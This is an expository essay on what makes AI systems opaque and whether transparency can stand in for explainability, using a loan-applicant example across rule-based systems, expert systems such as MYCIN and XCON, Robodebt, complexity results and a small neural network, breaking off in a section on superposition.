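# Opacity in symbolic and neural AI, and whether transparency can substitute for explainability

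## What does it mean to call an AI system opaque?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is opaque to a person who cannot know or understand what matters about how it reaches its outputs. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use AI systems to make or support decisions about people, who often cannot find out how the system arrived at a result. Sometimes the staff who run it cannot either. One remedy is to explain the decision. Another is to tell people where AI is in use, by whom and for what, without explaining its inner workings. Whether this disclosure can replace explanation depends on what a person lacks when a system is opaque to them, and partly on how its developers built it.

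In a symbolic system, people give the computer explicit symbols and rules that a human can read. A medical program might contain thousands of rules such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, test for meningitis", which the computer applies to the facts of a case. A system that consists mainly of such if-then rules is called rule-based. The philosopher John Haugeland nicknamed the symbolic tradition "Good Old-Fashioned AI" in 1985; its programs played chess, solved puzzles and held simple conversations. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, calls such programs transparent by design, in a sense, because they contain only what their programmers could think up. An ordinary user may not follow the code, but in Walmsley's view somebody could in principle.

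A neural network's behaviour, by contrast, depends on many numerical weights that no person writes. The network combines the numbers in its input layer by layer, according to these weights, to produce an output. During training on data, an automatic procedure repeatedly compares the outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Unlike a symbol in a rule, such as "debt", a weight does not refer to something in the world, or not in any standard way. In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine say the weights have a merely instrumental meaning, as the values that let the network minimise its prediction error.

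An AI system can be opaque even when nothing about it is hidden and an engineer can print out every weight. Héder, a researcher at the Hungarian institute SZTAKI, argues that people call such a machine a black box because they don't understand it, even though every detail is open to inspection. Philosophers writing about computer simulation called this "epistemic opacity" before the present generation of AI.

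### Definitions of opacity

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) argues that simulations raise new philosophical problems because scientists now rely on computations that no scientist can follow. It was a reply to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had claimed that simulations raise few if any such problems. Humphreys had already called these processes epistemically opaque in a 2004 book, and the paper separates a weaker sense of opacity from a stronger one. In the weaker sense, a process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t when X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at t, so a single unknown element is enough. In the stronger sense, a process is *essentially* opaque to X if X, given X's nature, could never know all of those elements.

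Plain opacity is therefore very common, and study can remove it. Essential opacity is a stronger condition. Humphreys had in mind computations so fast and complex that no person or group could reproduce or understand them in practice. Even essential opacity depends on the method used. He wrote that if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that a computer now has to solve numerically, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear.

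Humphreys's definition depends heavily on the word "relevant", whose meaning he let vary with the kind of process. In his example of a mathematical proof, one reader needs a certain step to accept the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to mention. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applies the definition to language models and adds the condition that the person responsible must be able to survey the steps soon enough for it to matter to her. On this version, a system that an auditor could work through in a year would be opaque to a clerk who must decide this afternoon.

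Critics have mostly objected to the weight that Humphreys put on the state of the knower. The philosopher Claus Beisbart holds that a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it *difficult* to know and understand why an outcome arose. *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) largely adopts his account. The two accounts differ in simple cases. If a lender sends full reasons to everyone it refuses, and one applicant never opens the envelope, the process is opaque to her by Humphreys's definition, since she does not know the relevant elements. On Beisbart's account it is hardly opaque, because she faces hardly any barrier to learning them.

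Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) raise a more practical objection in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*. They argue that a definition that refers only to what an agent knows or can know misses cases where it makes more sense to change the system than to improve the agent. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, likewise objects to tracing all opacity to the agent's limits. These objections seem right, but they don't require giving up Humphreys's insight that opacity is always opacity *to* someone. That insight can be combined with Beisbart's requirement of an obstacle, so that opacity means a person is unable to know or grasp what matters, not just that they haven't looked.

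### Where opacity comes from

The obstacle may lie in the machine, in the person or in the organisation that stands between them. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, made this point about systems that classify and rank people and their affairs, among them spam filters, fraud detection, search engines and credit scoring. She named three sources of opacity:

- secrecy, where a company or state deliberately keeps the system from view;
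- technical illiteracy, where the information is there but the reader lacks the training to use it;
- the characteristics of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they have to run, which can defeat a reader who has both access and training.

The blog essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* points out that Burrell did not define opacity itself. Her third source of opacity is close to what Humphreys had described. Her scheme is useful in practice because each source calls for a different remedy. A court order can end secrecy but does not help a reader who cannot follow statistics, and teaching that reader statistics will not make a very large network intelligible.

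In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, Cofone argues that less of the opacity people meet in practice is technical than the phrase "black box" suggests. His main case is nH Predict, a tool the US insurer UnitedHealth used to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. A Senate investigation found that the insurer's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the tool came into use. The company fought for years to limit what it had to reveal, until a federal court in Minnesota ordered it in March 2026 to hand over policies, training materials and documents about its internal AI review board. Anyone with the company's records could have seen the rise in denials without examining the model.

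One case cannot establish the "usually" in Cofone's title, and he grants that even the engineers who build deep networks often cannot say why a given input led to a given output. But he does show that an organisation can say its system is too complex to explain even when the question is unrelated to complexity, such as one about error rates.

The best argument for secrecy is that it prevents people from gaming the system. Walmsley mentions job applicants who learn that screening software prefers Oxford and Cambridge, and who could then add those names to a CV in invisible white text. Cofone replies that the argument holds only where people can change whether they meet the criterion, can do so easily, and do not improve their real standing in the process. The white text meets all three conditions, but a borrower who builds up a better payment record to satisfy a credit model meets at most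 the first, and she becomes a better risk by doing so.

Mann and colleagues expand Burrell's three sources of opacity to eight, and several of the additions apply to old software as much as to new networks. Knowledge of a system can be lost, as it has been in firms that still depend on programs in COBOL, a language of the 1950s, while the last people who can maintain them retire. Programmers depend on colleagues whose work they are not competent to check. The tools for analysing a system may not exist, or nobody may have the money, time or computing power to run them. Mann and colleagues also split Burrell's technical source into complexity and what they call foreign representation, where a network stores information in a form, or about patterns, that humans do not share. They sensibly suggest finding out first whether someone is concealing the system, then whether the relevant experts can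 understand it. If the experts can, the layperson's difficulty probably comes from a lack of skill, knowledge or tools rather than from the system itself.

### Opaque to whom, and for what

Most researchers in explainable AI, the field that builds tools for making AI systems understandable, regard rules, decision trees and linear models as transparent and deep neural networks as opaque, and treat opacity as a property of the systems themselves. Facchini and Termine call this the received view and reject it. They argue that whether a system is opaque depends on the purposes, background knowledge and cognitive abilities of the person dealing with it.

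Facchini and Termine give two examples from science. Researchers who model human vision regard deep networks as *more* transparent than symbolic models, because a network also helps to show how an architecture somewhat like the brain's could carry out the task. A molecular biologist who wants to know how certain mutations lead to a disease would probably find a decision tree and a deep network equally opaque. She can read the whole tree, but it does not describe the mechanism in the cell. Facchini and Termine distinguish three kinds of opacity. *Access opacity* is difficulty in understanding the system's structure and functioning. *Link opacity*, the biologist's problem, is a lack of information about the phenomenon the system models. *Semantic opacity* arises when a person can attach no meaning to the information the system stores or to the inferences it draws.

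A loan decision also shows that opacity depends on the person and their purpose. Suppose a lender's AI system consists of a few hand-written rules and uses three inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An applicant's income is 0.5, her debt 0.6 and her time in her present job 0.2, and the lender refuses her. The engineer who wrote the rules can trace the refusal line by line, so nothing about the system is opaque to him when he is checking that it runs as intended. The system is opaque to the applicant, who wants to know whether the lender treated her fairly and what she should do next. She has only a letter of refusal, and even if she had the rules, she might not have the training to read them. The system may also be opaque to the engineer if he wants to know why people fail to repay loans, because he can't learn that from his rules.

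Mann and colleagues think that opacity also has an objective side, and that a deep network is objectively more opaque than a hand-coded rule-based system. This conflicts less than it seems to with the view that opacity depends on the purpose and the reader. Once we fix the purpose (say, tracing how the output came about) and assume a competent reader, one system can be objectively harder to understand than another. Facchini and Termine suspect that the received view took hold because most people in the field are computer scientists, who have this purpose and the relevant training. Its ranking of systems may be sound for them, but it does not automatically carry over to an applicant, a judge or a biologist.

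### What people mean by transparency

The word "transparency" is used too loosely to be simply the opposite of "opacity". In computing, it can even mean that the user does not notice a process at all. Andrada, Clowes and Smart's *Varieties of Transparency* distinguishes seeing *through* a technology, as people do with a tool so familiar that they attend only to the task, from seeing *into* it. People who call for transparent AI want to see into it. Information transparency, a term Matteo Turilli and Luciano Floridi used in 2009, is the general practice of making information available to those who need it. One form of it is disclosure of use, which means telling people that an organisation uses AI, where, by whom and for what.

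Walmsley sorts the demands by what the information is about. Outward transparency concerns the relation between an AI system and the people around it, and he identifies three kinds. First, developers can be open about values, including why they built the system, what design choices they made and how they profit from it. Second, they can be honest about the system's capabilities, which publicity often misrepresents. Walmsley cites a 2019 *New Scientist* tweet announcing that AI simulations had made it possible to predict the future. Third, people can know that they are dealing with AI. His example is a chatbot that handled customers' first messages to the airline Aer Lingus on Twitter and didn't disclose what it was unless somebody asked. The expert group that advised the European Commission recommended all three kinds of openness in its 2019 guidelines.

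Functional transparency concerns a system's inner workings. Walmsley borrows a distinction from philosophy between a type, meaning a general kind, and a token, meaning one instance of it. Type functional transparency is openness about how the system works in general, and token functional transparency is openness about how it reached a particular decision. He illustrates both with COMPAS, a program that several US states have used to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, based on the answers to 137 questions. A prisoner with a risk score of 80% who asks how the program weighs answers about family against answers about education, for example, is asking about the type. If he asks why he got 80%, he is asking about the token.

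The answers are related but not interchangeable. Someone who knows the general method and the prisoner's answers can work out the reasons for his score. Someone who doesn't know the general method may still be able to explain the score if he scored especially high on a few measures. The general method can also matter in itself, for instance to someone who asks whether a postcode should count against a person at all.

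Walmsley argues that honesty is enough to achieve outward transparency, whereas functional transparency about machine learning is much harder and sometimes impossible. Where it is impossible, he proposes that people should at least be able to contest the outcome. His argument is plausible as a claim about technical difficulty but too hopeful as a forecast of what organisations will do, since most of the information that UnitedHealth fought to withhold was technically easy to supply.

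Hayes and colleagues treat transparency as a state of affairs, and always as transparency of something, for some audience, for some purpose. Releasing information is therefore not enough. The audience must also be able to access and understand it, and it must answer their question. A lender that mentions its AI system in a footnote to a long digital report has disclosed the system without informing its applicants. The draft standard IEEE P7001, which Héder describes, distinguishes between users, bystanders and experts such as auditors and accident investigators. A line like "other users who listened to this also liked the following" may satisfy a user but would not satisfy an investigator.

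### Explainability, interpretability and the applicant's questions

Walmsley defines functional transparency in terms of explainability, both for single decisions and for systems in general. Other authors use the terms differently, and some treat transparency, explainability and interpretability as near-synonyms, but it is useful to distinguish them. Explainability is the possibility of giving a person a true and usable account of how a system reached a decision. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand a model's internal workings, and also the name of the research field that studies them. A lender with a short list of readable rules has a highly interpretable system, but if it keeps the list secret, its applicants still get no explanation. Telling a rejected applicant that she "did not meet the criteria" would be true but would give her nothing she could use. A plausible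 account that cited her debt would be worse if the system had actually rejected her because she had been in her job for only a short time.

With these terms in hand one can say more exactly what the applicant is missing. She can ask four questions:

1. Was AI used?
2. What kind of system was it, and on what data?
3. Why was I refused?
4. What would have changed the result?

Whether the lender used AI is a question of outward transparency. Here she is worse off than the airline's customers, who at least knew they were exchanging messages with something and could ask it what it was. She has no reason to suspect that a system is scoring her form in the background. The kind of system and its data lie on the border between outward transparency and functional transparency about the type. Why the lender refused her is a question about the token. So is the last question, which calls for a counterfactual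 explanation, a statement of what would have had to differ in her inputs for the decision to change. Even a true account of the lender's reasons may not provide one. If the lender tells her that her debt was too high, she still does not know whether 0.5 would have been low enough, or whether a longer time in her job would have made up for it.

A loan applicant can learn from disclosure of use whether AI was involved. A fuller notice may also name the type of system and describe the data behind it, which covers part of what she asks about the system, though probably not how it weighs debt against income. The notice cannot give the reasons for any one refusal, because every applicant receives the same notice, including those the lender accepts.

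## Why are large rule-based systems hard to inspect?

Some philosophers argue that large rule-based systems are hard to inspect only if someone makes them so. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, describes old-fashioned AI as a set of explicitly coded rules in the form of a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. He calls this kind of automation "inherently explicable" because the code makes the reasons for each decision explicit. In his view, it becomes opaque only if the institution using it does not want people to know how it decides. Walmsley cites Robbins to support his own view that such programs are transparent in principle.

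If they are right, a lender that wants to be able to explain its refusals can use hand-written rules, as Robbins recommends. He says an explanation should give "all (and only) the considerations" that contributed to the decision, so that a person can judge whether the decision was justified. A short list of readable rules can meet this demanding standard, but meeting it becomes harder when there are many rules and several apply to the same case.

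### How a rule engine reaches a decision

A rule engine, the program that applies the rules, works in cycles. It first compares the conditions of every rule with the facts of the case and collects the rules whose conditions all hold. If there are several, it picks one according to a fixed policy, a step called conflict resolution. The policy may be to take the rule that comes first in the list, has the highest priority number, uses the newest facts, or is the most specific, meaning it has the most conditions. The engine then carries out, or "fires", the chosen rule. This may settle the case, or it may add a new fact, such as "this applicant is high risk", which can make further rules match in the next cycle. The engine records the rules that fired and the facts they used in a log called a trace.

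Suppose the lender's system contains these two rules:

- Rule A: refuse if debt is above 0.5 and time in job is below 0.3.
- Rule B: approve if income is at least 0.5.

The applicant's figures (income 0.5, debt 0.6, time in job 0.2) match both rules. An engine that prefers the more specific rule fires rule A, which has two conditions where rule B has one, and refuses her. An engine that tries rule B first approves her. Someone who understood both rules would still need to know the conflict policy to predict the decision, and that policy is either in the engine's settings or is just the order in which someone typed the rules.

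The trace of her refusal correctly lists rule A, her debt and her time in the job. It omits rule B because that rule never fired, so it doesn't show that her income met one of the lender's own tests for approval, or that a different setting would have given her the loan. These may be the most useful facts in the system if she wants to argue that the lender treated her unfairly. An engineer can make the engine log every rule that matched, but this makes the trace much longer.

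The number of pairs of rules to compare grows much faster than the number of rules. Twenty rules give 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2), and a thousand give 499,500. Many of these pairs are harmless, either because both rules lead to the same result or because their conditions can never hold together, but somebody has to check. Checking pairs is not enough once the conclusion of one rule becomes a condition of another. A programmer who adds a single rule can change the outcome of cases that older rules used to settle, without editing those rules.

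### What the builders of expert systems found

Researchers ran into these problems in the 1970s and 1980s, when they built expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. One of the best known was MYCIN, a Stanford program with several hundred rules for diagnosing bacterial infections and recommending antibiotics. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify the organism causing an infection, it looked for rules that could establish the organism's identity, then tried to determine whether their conditions were met, asking the physician for facts it could not infer.

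This design let physicians ask two kinds of question. When MYCIN prompted for a fact, the physician could type WHY to see the rule it was evaluating, and type WHY again to see the goal that rule served. After MYCIN reached a conclusion, the physician could type HOW to see the rules that had led to it. This helped anyone checking a line of reasoning, and it is roughly what Robbins and Walmsley have in mind.

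William Clancey found the limits of these answers when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), he pointed out that the rules often omit their justification. One rule advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. The drug can permanently stain growing teeth, but the rule did not include this reason, so a student who asked why could only be shown the rule itself. A physician who knows the reason can judge when to make an exception, such as when the infection is more dangerous than the stain.

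Clancey also found that the rule writers had built tactics into the order of the conditions. One rule about alcoholic patients checked the patient's age first so that the program would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. In the displayed rule, however, the age condition looks like one more piece of medical evidence.

William Swartout built XPLAIN, also from 1983, to supply the missing reasons. He was working on a program that advised physicians on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. Instead of writing its instructions directly, he gave XPLAIN medical facts, such as that high calcium and digitalis can each disturb the heart's rhythm, and general principles, such as lowering the dose when something else adds to the danger. XPLAIN derived the program from these and recorded the derivation. If a physician asked why the program asked for the patient's calcium level, XPLAIN could use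 the record to give the medical reason. The method works, but somebody has to write down the facts and principles first, and most people who write rules never do.

Size was the main problem at Digital Equipment Corporation, which used a system called XCON to check customers' computer orders and work out how the components should fit together. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that XCON had grown over seven years to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That is about 19 million pairs of rules and about sixty changed rules a week. XCON still performed well enough, but its maintainers found it increasingly hard to change, and Digital developed a new rule language to give the rules more structure.

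XCON is a difficult case for Robbins's view, because its maintainers had access to every rule, in a language they knew. They kept the system running, so inspection was evidently possible, but it took a staff of specialists and never ended. About half the rules changed each year, so even an auditor who had mastered the whole rule base would soon have been out of date.

The largest attempt of this kind is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to write down human common sense by hand, in a formal language that a computer can draw conclusions from. Lenat and Gary Marcus defended Cyc in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) and proposed combining it with language models. They argued that people can inspect even a long chain of reasoning in such a system, because all of it is always available and people can document and audit the source of the knowledge behind each step.

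The computer scientist Ernest Davis was more critical. In a 2015 survey of common-sense reasoning, he and Gary Marcus noted that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained, what it could do and where it failed. This criticism is compatible with the defence, because Cyc may be able to display every step of one argument while outsiders still don't know what else it contains or which questions it would get wrong. Outsiders know so little partly because a private company owns Cyc, as Robbins would expect. But publishing all of it would not have helped much, because it holds tens of millions of statements. Reading ten million of them at ten seconds each would take almost fourteen years of full-time work.

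### How hard it is to compute an explanation

Even if no person can read all the rules, a computer might be able to extract the reasons for one decision. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) analyses how much computation this takes in the worst case. It covers four questions about different kinds of model, all with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output.

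| Question about one decision | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change in the inputs that would alter the result? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Is a given part of the inputs enough to guarantee the result? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest part of the inputs that guarantees the result? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
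| If only some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a "yes"? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" here means polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For NP-complete problems, a proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none. For coNP-complete problems, a counterexample is easy to check. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still under standard assumptions, and #P-complete problems are hard counting problems.

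The table mostly supports the common belief that trees are easier to explain than networks. Its first question is the one the applicant would ask, which is what would have changed the result, and a computer can answer it quickly for a tree. But finding the shortest sufficient reason can be hard even for a tree. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational complexity is the right definition of interpretability, and they note that the worst case may be a poor guide to how hard a class of models is to interpret in practice.

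Decision trees are also an unusually convenient way to write rules, because every case follows exactly one path and the rules cannot conflict. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, studied ordered lists of rules, in which the first matching rule decides the case and a default rule at the end catches everything else. They define an explanation as a set of facts about the case that guarantees the result, but would no longer do so if any fact were removed. For a tree, such a set can be found in polynomial time. (The table covers a different problem, finding the smallest such set.) For an ordered list, finding even one is NP-hard, or at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

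The difficulty comes from the order of the rules, because each rule has an unwritten condition that none of the rules above it matched. A lender's list might have many rules for refusing people, followed by a default rule that approves everyone else. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that deciding whether a list like this could ever reach its default is NP-complete. With enough overlapping rules, the lender could understand each one and still be unable to work out whether the list would approve anybody.

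Their small examples also show how an accurate trace can mislead. In lending terms, one of them looks like this:

1. If debt is high and time in job is short, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if there is a guarantor, approve.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

The system refuses a loan to an applicant with high debt, a short time in her job and no guarantor, and the trace contains only the first rule. She pays off her debt and applies again. Now neither rule matches, so the system refuses her by default. Her lack of a guarantor was enough for a refusal all along. To get the loan, she needs a guarantor and either lower debt or more time in the job. By Robbins's standard, the trace did not contain all the considerations.

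A trace can also include conditions that the decision didn't depend on. Suppose a lender wants to approve anyone who has both a high income and low debt, and also anyone who has both a long-held job and a guarantor. In another example, a programmer converts a decision tree for this kind of policy into a list of rules, one of which has four conditions: the income is high, the debt is *not* low, the job is long-held and there is a guarantor. An applicant whom this rule approves might conclude from the trace that her debt counted in her favour, when her job and guarantor were enough for approval.

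Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, show that superfluous conditions are very common in decision trees, and unavoidable for some policies. For example, a lender might refuse anyone who shows at least one of ten warning signs. A tree has to test the signs one at a time, so if an applicant shows only the last sign tested, her path has ten conditions. Nine of them record that she did not show the other signs, although the tenth alone is enough to refuse her. The same holds for any number of signs and any testing order.

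They found superfluous conditions in textbook examples and even in "optimal sparse" trees, which come from tools designed to produce the simplest trees possible. In published trees of this kind, between 55% and 75% of the paths contained at least one superfluous condition, and one path had five conditions where two would do. In some trees trained on more complex data, the superfluous conditions on a path outnumbered the necessary ones by more than seven to one.

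A simple remedy is for the computer to drop one condition from the path and check whether any path to a different result has become possible. If so, it puts the condition back. Otherwise, it leaves the condition out. It then tries the next one. The whole process takes negligible time.

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. That seems too strong, because a path with a few unnecessary conditions is still true and readable, and a computer can shorten it precisely because the tree is explicit. Ordered lists are harder in theory, but Ignatiev and Marques-Silva report that modern solvers handled the lists people use in practice very efficiently and could usually find every explanation of a decision. The results do count against treating the trace as the explanation, since explicit rules make a good explanation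 possible but producing it takes further computation.

### A proof that nobody can read

Simple rules can also generate reasoning that is far too long for anyone to follow. Three whole numbers a, b and c form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether all the natural numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that they cannot. Such a division is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not once 7,825 is included.

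They gave each number a variable that is true if the number is in the first group and false if it is in the second. Each triple adds two conditions, that at least one of its members is in the first group and at least one is in the second. The program that writes out these conditions is 19 lines long. A solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy all the conditions at once, went through the possibilities in a million parts, taking about two days on 800 processor cores. Its record of why every part fails fills almost 200 terabytes. At 1,500 characters a minute, a person would need around 250,000 years to read it.

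A computer checked the record in about 16,000 hours of processor time. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016), in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, later rebuilt the proof and confirmed all million parts with a formally verified checker. People still have to trust that the original conditions express the problem correctly, but they can read the 19 lines those conditions come from.

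The last step of the argument is easy to follow. Every successful division of the numbers up to 7,824 puts 5,180 and 5,865 in one group and 625 and 7,800 in the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't go in either group. But nobody can explain in a few lines why those four numbers must be divided this way. Heule and colleagues describe proofs of this kind as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view, and they leave open whether a readable proof exists.

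A lender's rules will never produce a proof like this, but it is useful as a limiting case because it has none of the other sources of opacity. Nobody keeps it secret, experts wrote the program, every step follows an explicit rule, and the record leaves nothing out. It still comes close to what Humphreys called essential opacity, because no person could ever know all of its steps. A computer can verify that a conclusion follows from the rules without helping a person understand why.

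### Robodebt: one simple rule

Even a small set of rules can be opaque to the people it affects. From 2016 the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office had only yearly totals, so the scheme divided the yearly income evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the average was higher and the person could not show that they had earned less, the government claimed a debt.

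Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and truthfully declared no income while she received benefits. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, including the thirteen in which she earned nothing, so she appears to have claimed benefits she was not entitled to.

Anyone can follow this calculation, but the letters did not make clear how the government had reached its figures. Many recipients had to search for years-old payslips to disprove a debt they could not understand. In 2019 the government conceded in court that it had no lawful basis for a debt it had calculated this way. A federal judge later found that it had unlawfully claimed such debts from about 433,000 people, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

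Robodebt partly confirms Robbins's view, since much of the opacity was what Burrell calls secrecy, and the government could have ended it with a clearer letter. But publishing the rule would not have been enough to expose its faults. The arithmetic was correct, but the rule assumed that people earn the same amount all year, and the government had no legal authority to treat an average as proof of a debt. Clancey had complained that MYCIN's rules left out their justification, whereas Robodebt's rule had no adequate justification.

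### How much of the opposing view survives

Robbins's claim is strongest for a single decision, if an engineer has the rules, the engine's settings and the facts of the case. The engineer can rerun the case with one input changed and see whether the result changes. Even with several thousand rules, the lender could usually find out why it refused the applicant and what would have led to an approval. But the lender has to do this work and cannot just send the applicant the trace.

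He is wrong to add that rules become opaque only when an institution hides them. XCON's maintainers had full access and still struggled. Walmsley's more careful version, that there is no obstacle in principle, may well be true, but an auditor with three months to examine a system needs to know what is feasible in practice. She also cannot learn from the rules alone whether each one is justified.

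However large a rule-based system gets, the terms in its hand-written rules still have a meaning that a network's weights lack. Anyone who finds rule A can therefore object to it, ask who chose 0.5 as the debt limit, or propose 0.7 instead.

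## Why are neural networks hard to inspect?

Training sets the weights in a neural network, so there is no programmer to ask why a weight is 0.5 rather than 0.7. Søgaard (2024) nevertheless argues in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* that networks are less opaque than people, because an engineer could print out every step a network takes but not a doctor's thoughts during a diagnosis. But a printout only helps a reader who can tell what the numbers do, which can be hard even with only eight numbers.

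### A network with two units

A neural network consists of units, also called neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight and adds up the results. It then usually applies a simple function to the total and passes the result, called its activation, to the next layer. One common function, ReLU (rectified linear unit), replaces negative values with zero and leaves all others unchanged. Without such a function, extra layers would add nothing to what the network can compute, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, but anyone with access to the network can read the values in them.

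Suppose the lender replaces its rules with a network that has one hidden layer of two units. With i for income, d for debt and t for time in job, it computes:

- h1 = ReLU(2i − d + t)
- h2 = ReLU(d − i + 0.5t)
- score = h1 − 2 × h2

For the applicant (income 0.5, debt 0.6, time in job 0.2), h1 is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.6 and h2 is 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.2. Her score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The lender approves any score of at least 0.3, so it refuses her.

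An auditor wants to know whether the applicant's short time in the job lowered her score. It did not, but he might conclude from the weights that a longer time would have helped a little. Time in job has a weight of 1 in the first unit, which raises the score, and 0.5 in the second, which lowers it. When both units are active (above zero), the score is (2i − d + t) − 2(d − i + 0.5t), which simplifies to 4i − 3d because time in job cancels out. With her income and debt, both units stay active however long she has been in the job, so her score would always be 0.2.

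Concluding that the network ignores time in job would also be wrong. If her debt falls to 0.3, the second unit's sum is −0.1, which ReLU turns into zero. The score is then 2i − d + t, or 0.9, and each further 0.1 of time in the job adds 0.1 until her time reaches 0.4. At that point the second unit becomes active again and more time adds nothing. Another applicant has an income of 0.1, a debt of 0.9 and a time in job of 0.2, so only the second unit is active. His score is 2i − 2d − t, so a longer time in the job would lower it.

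The same two weights can therefore make time in job irrelevant, helpful or harmful, depending on the other inputs. Rules in a large rule base also interact, but a reader can see what each rule is about. The number of possible formulas for the score grows quickly with the number of hidden units. With three inputs and one hidden layer, two units allow at most four formulas (this network uses three), while a hundred units allow up to 166,751. Each formula is a weighted sum, and only one applies to any given case, but a different one may apply to the next applicant.

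Even the size of a weight means little by itself. If an engineer doubles the three weights going into the second unit and changes the weight on its output from −2 to −1, every score stays the same even though half of the network's eight weights have changed. The order of the units is also arbitrary, and Søgaard notes that a set of only ten can be arranged in more than 3.5 million ways. An auditor who compared two lenders' networks weight by weight might never notice that they treat every applicant identically.

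### How training sets the weights

Training usually starts from random weights. The standard procedure, gradient descent, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error in the outputs, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Suppose the training data include a past borrower with exactly the applicant's figures who repaid his loan, so that the desired score is 1. The network gives 0.2. One training step, using the squared error and a step size of 0.01, changes all eight weights, none by more than 0.02. The weight of time in job goes from 1 to 1.0032 in the first unit and from 0.5 to 0.4936 in the second. The score for these figures rises to about 0.26. The two effects of time in job also no longer cancel exactly, so it now counts slightly in the applicant's favour. Nobody at the lender chose this change, which came from adjusting the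 weights to fit one borrower's repayment.

The next case starts from these new weights, so its effect depends on the earlier cases. After millions of such steps, each weight reflects a great many borrowers, and no one can attribute its value to any one of them. The people who wrote MYCIN's rules could have supplied the missing reasons later, but no person chose the weights, so no one can supply reasons for them in the same way.

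### Features that share units

A hidden unit may not correspond to any recognizable concept. The first unit of the lender's network rises with income and time in job and falls with debt, so an engineer might label it "ability to pay". The second rises with debt and falls with income, which suggests "financial strain", but it also rises with time in job, which would not normally indicate strain.

The same problem is more severe in large networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that may respond to city names, date formats, program code and proper names, depending on the context. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as that a text is in French or that a picture contains a dog's snout.

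A feature can also be spread over many neurons, which is called a distributed representation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two meanings of this term with an example from neuroscience. Suppose neurons must represent sixteen items, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. The simplest code uses sixteen neurons, one for each item, such as "red triangle" or "red square". A code that is distributed in the first sense has four neurons for shape and four for colour, so two neurons together represent a red triangle. Each neuron still has a clear meaning. A code that is distributed in the second sense needs only four neurons, because four neurons that can each be on or off have sixteen possible combinations. Each neuron is then on for half of the items, and what it stands for depends on an arbitrary numbering of the items.

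### Superposition

Elhage and colleagues, mainly at the AI company Anthropic, use "superposition" to mean that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, or roughly, more features than neurons. Others had suspected that this happens, but Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in small networks and described it in the way that is now usual. They treat the activations of a layer as the coordinates of a point, and each feature as a direction in that space. A layer with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, so a third has to overlap with at least one of them.

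Suppose a larger lending network stores three rare facts about applicants in two activations, which in this layer may be negative. The three directions lie 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

- the applicant has a guarantor: (1, 0)
- the applicant earns a foreign salary: (−0.5, 0.87)
- the applicant has recently moved: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read off a fact, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching coordinate of the fact's direction and adds the two products. If only the guarantor fact is true of the applicant, the activations are 1 and 0, so the reading is 1 for the guarantor and −0.5 each for the salary and the move. This overlap between facts is called interference, and it is the same for every pair of the three. It does no harm here because ReLU replaces both negative readings with zero, which leaves the right answer.

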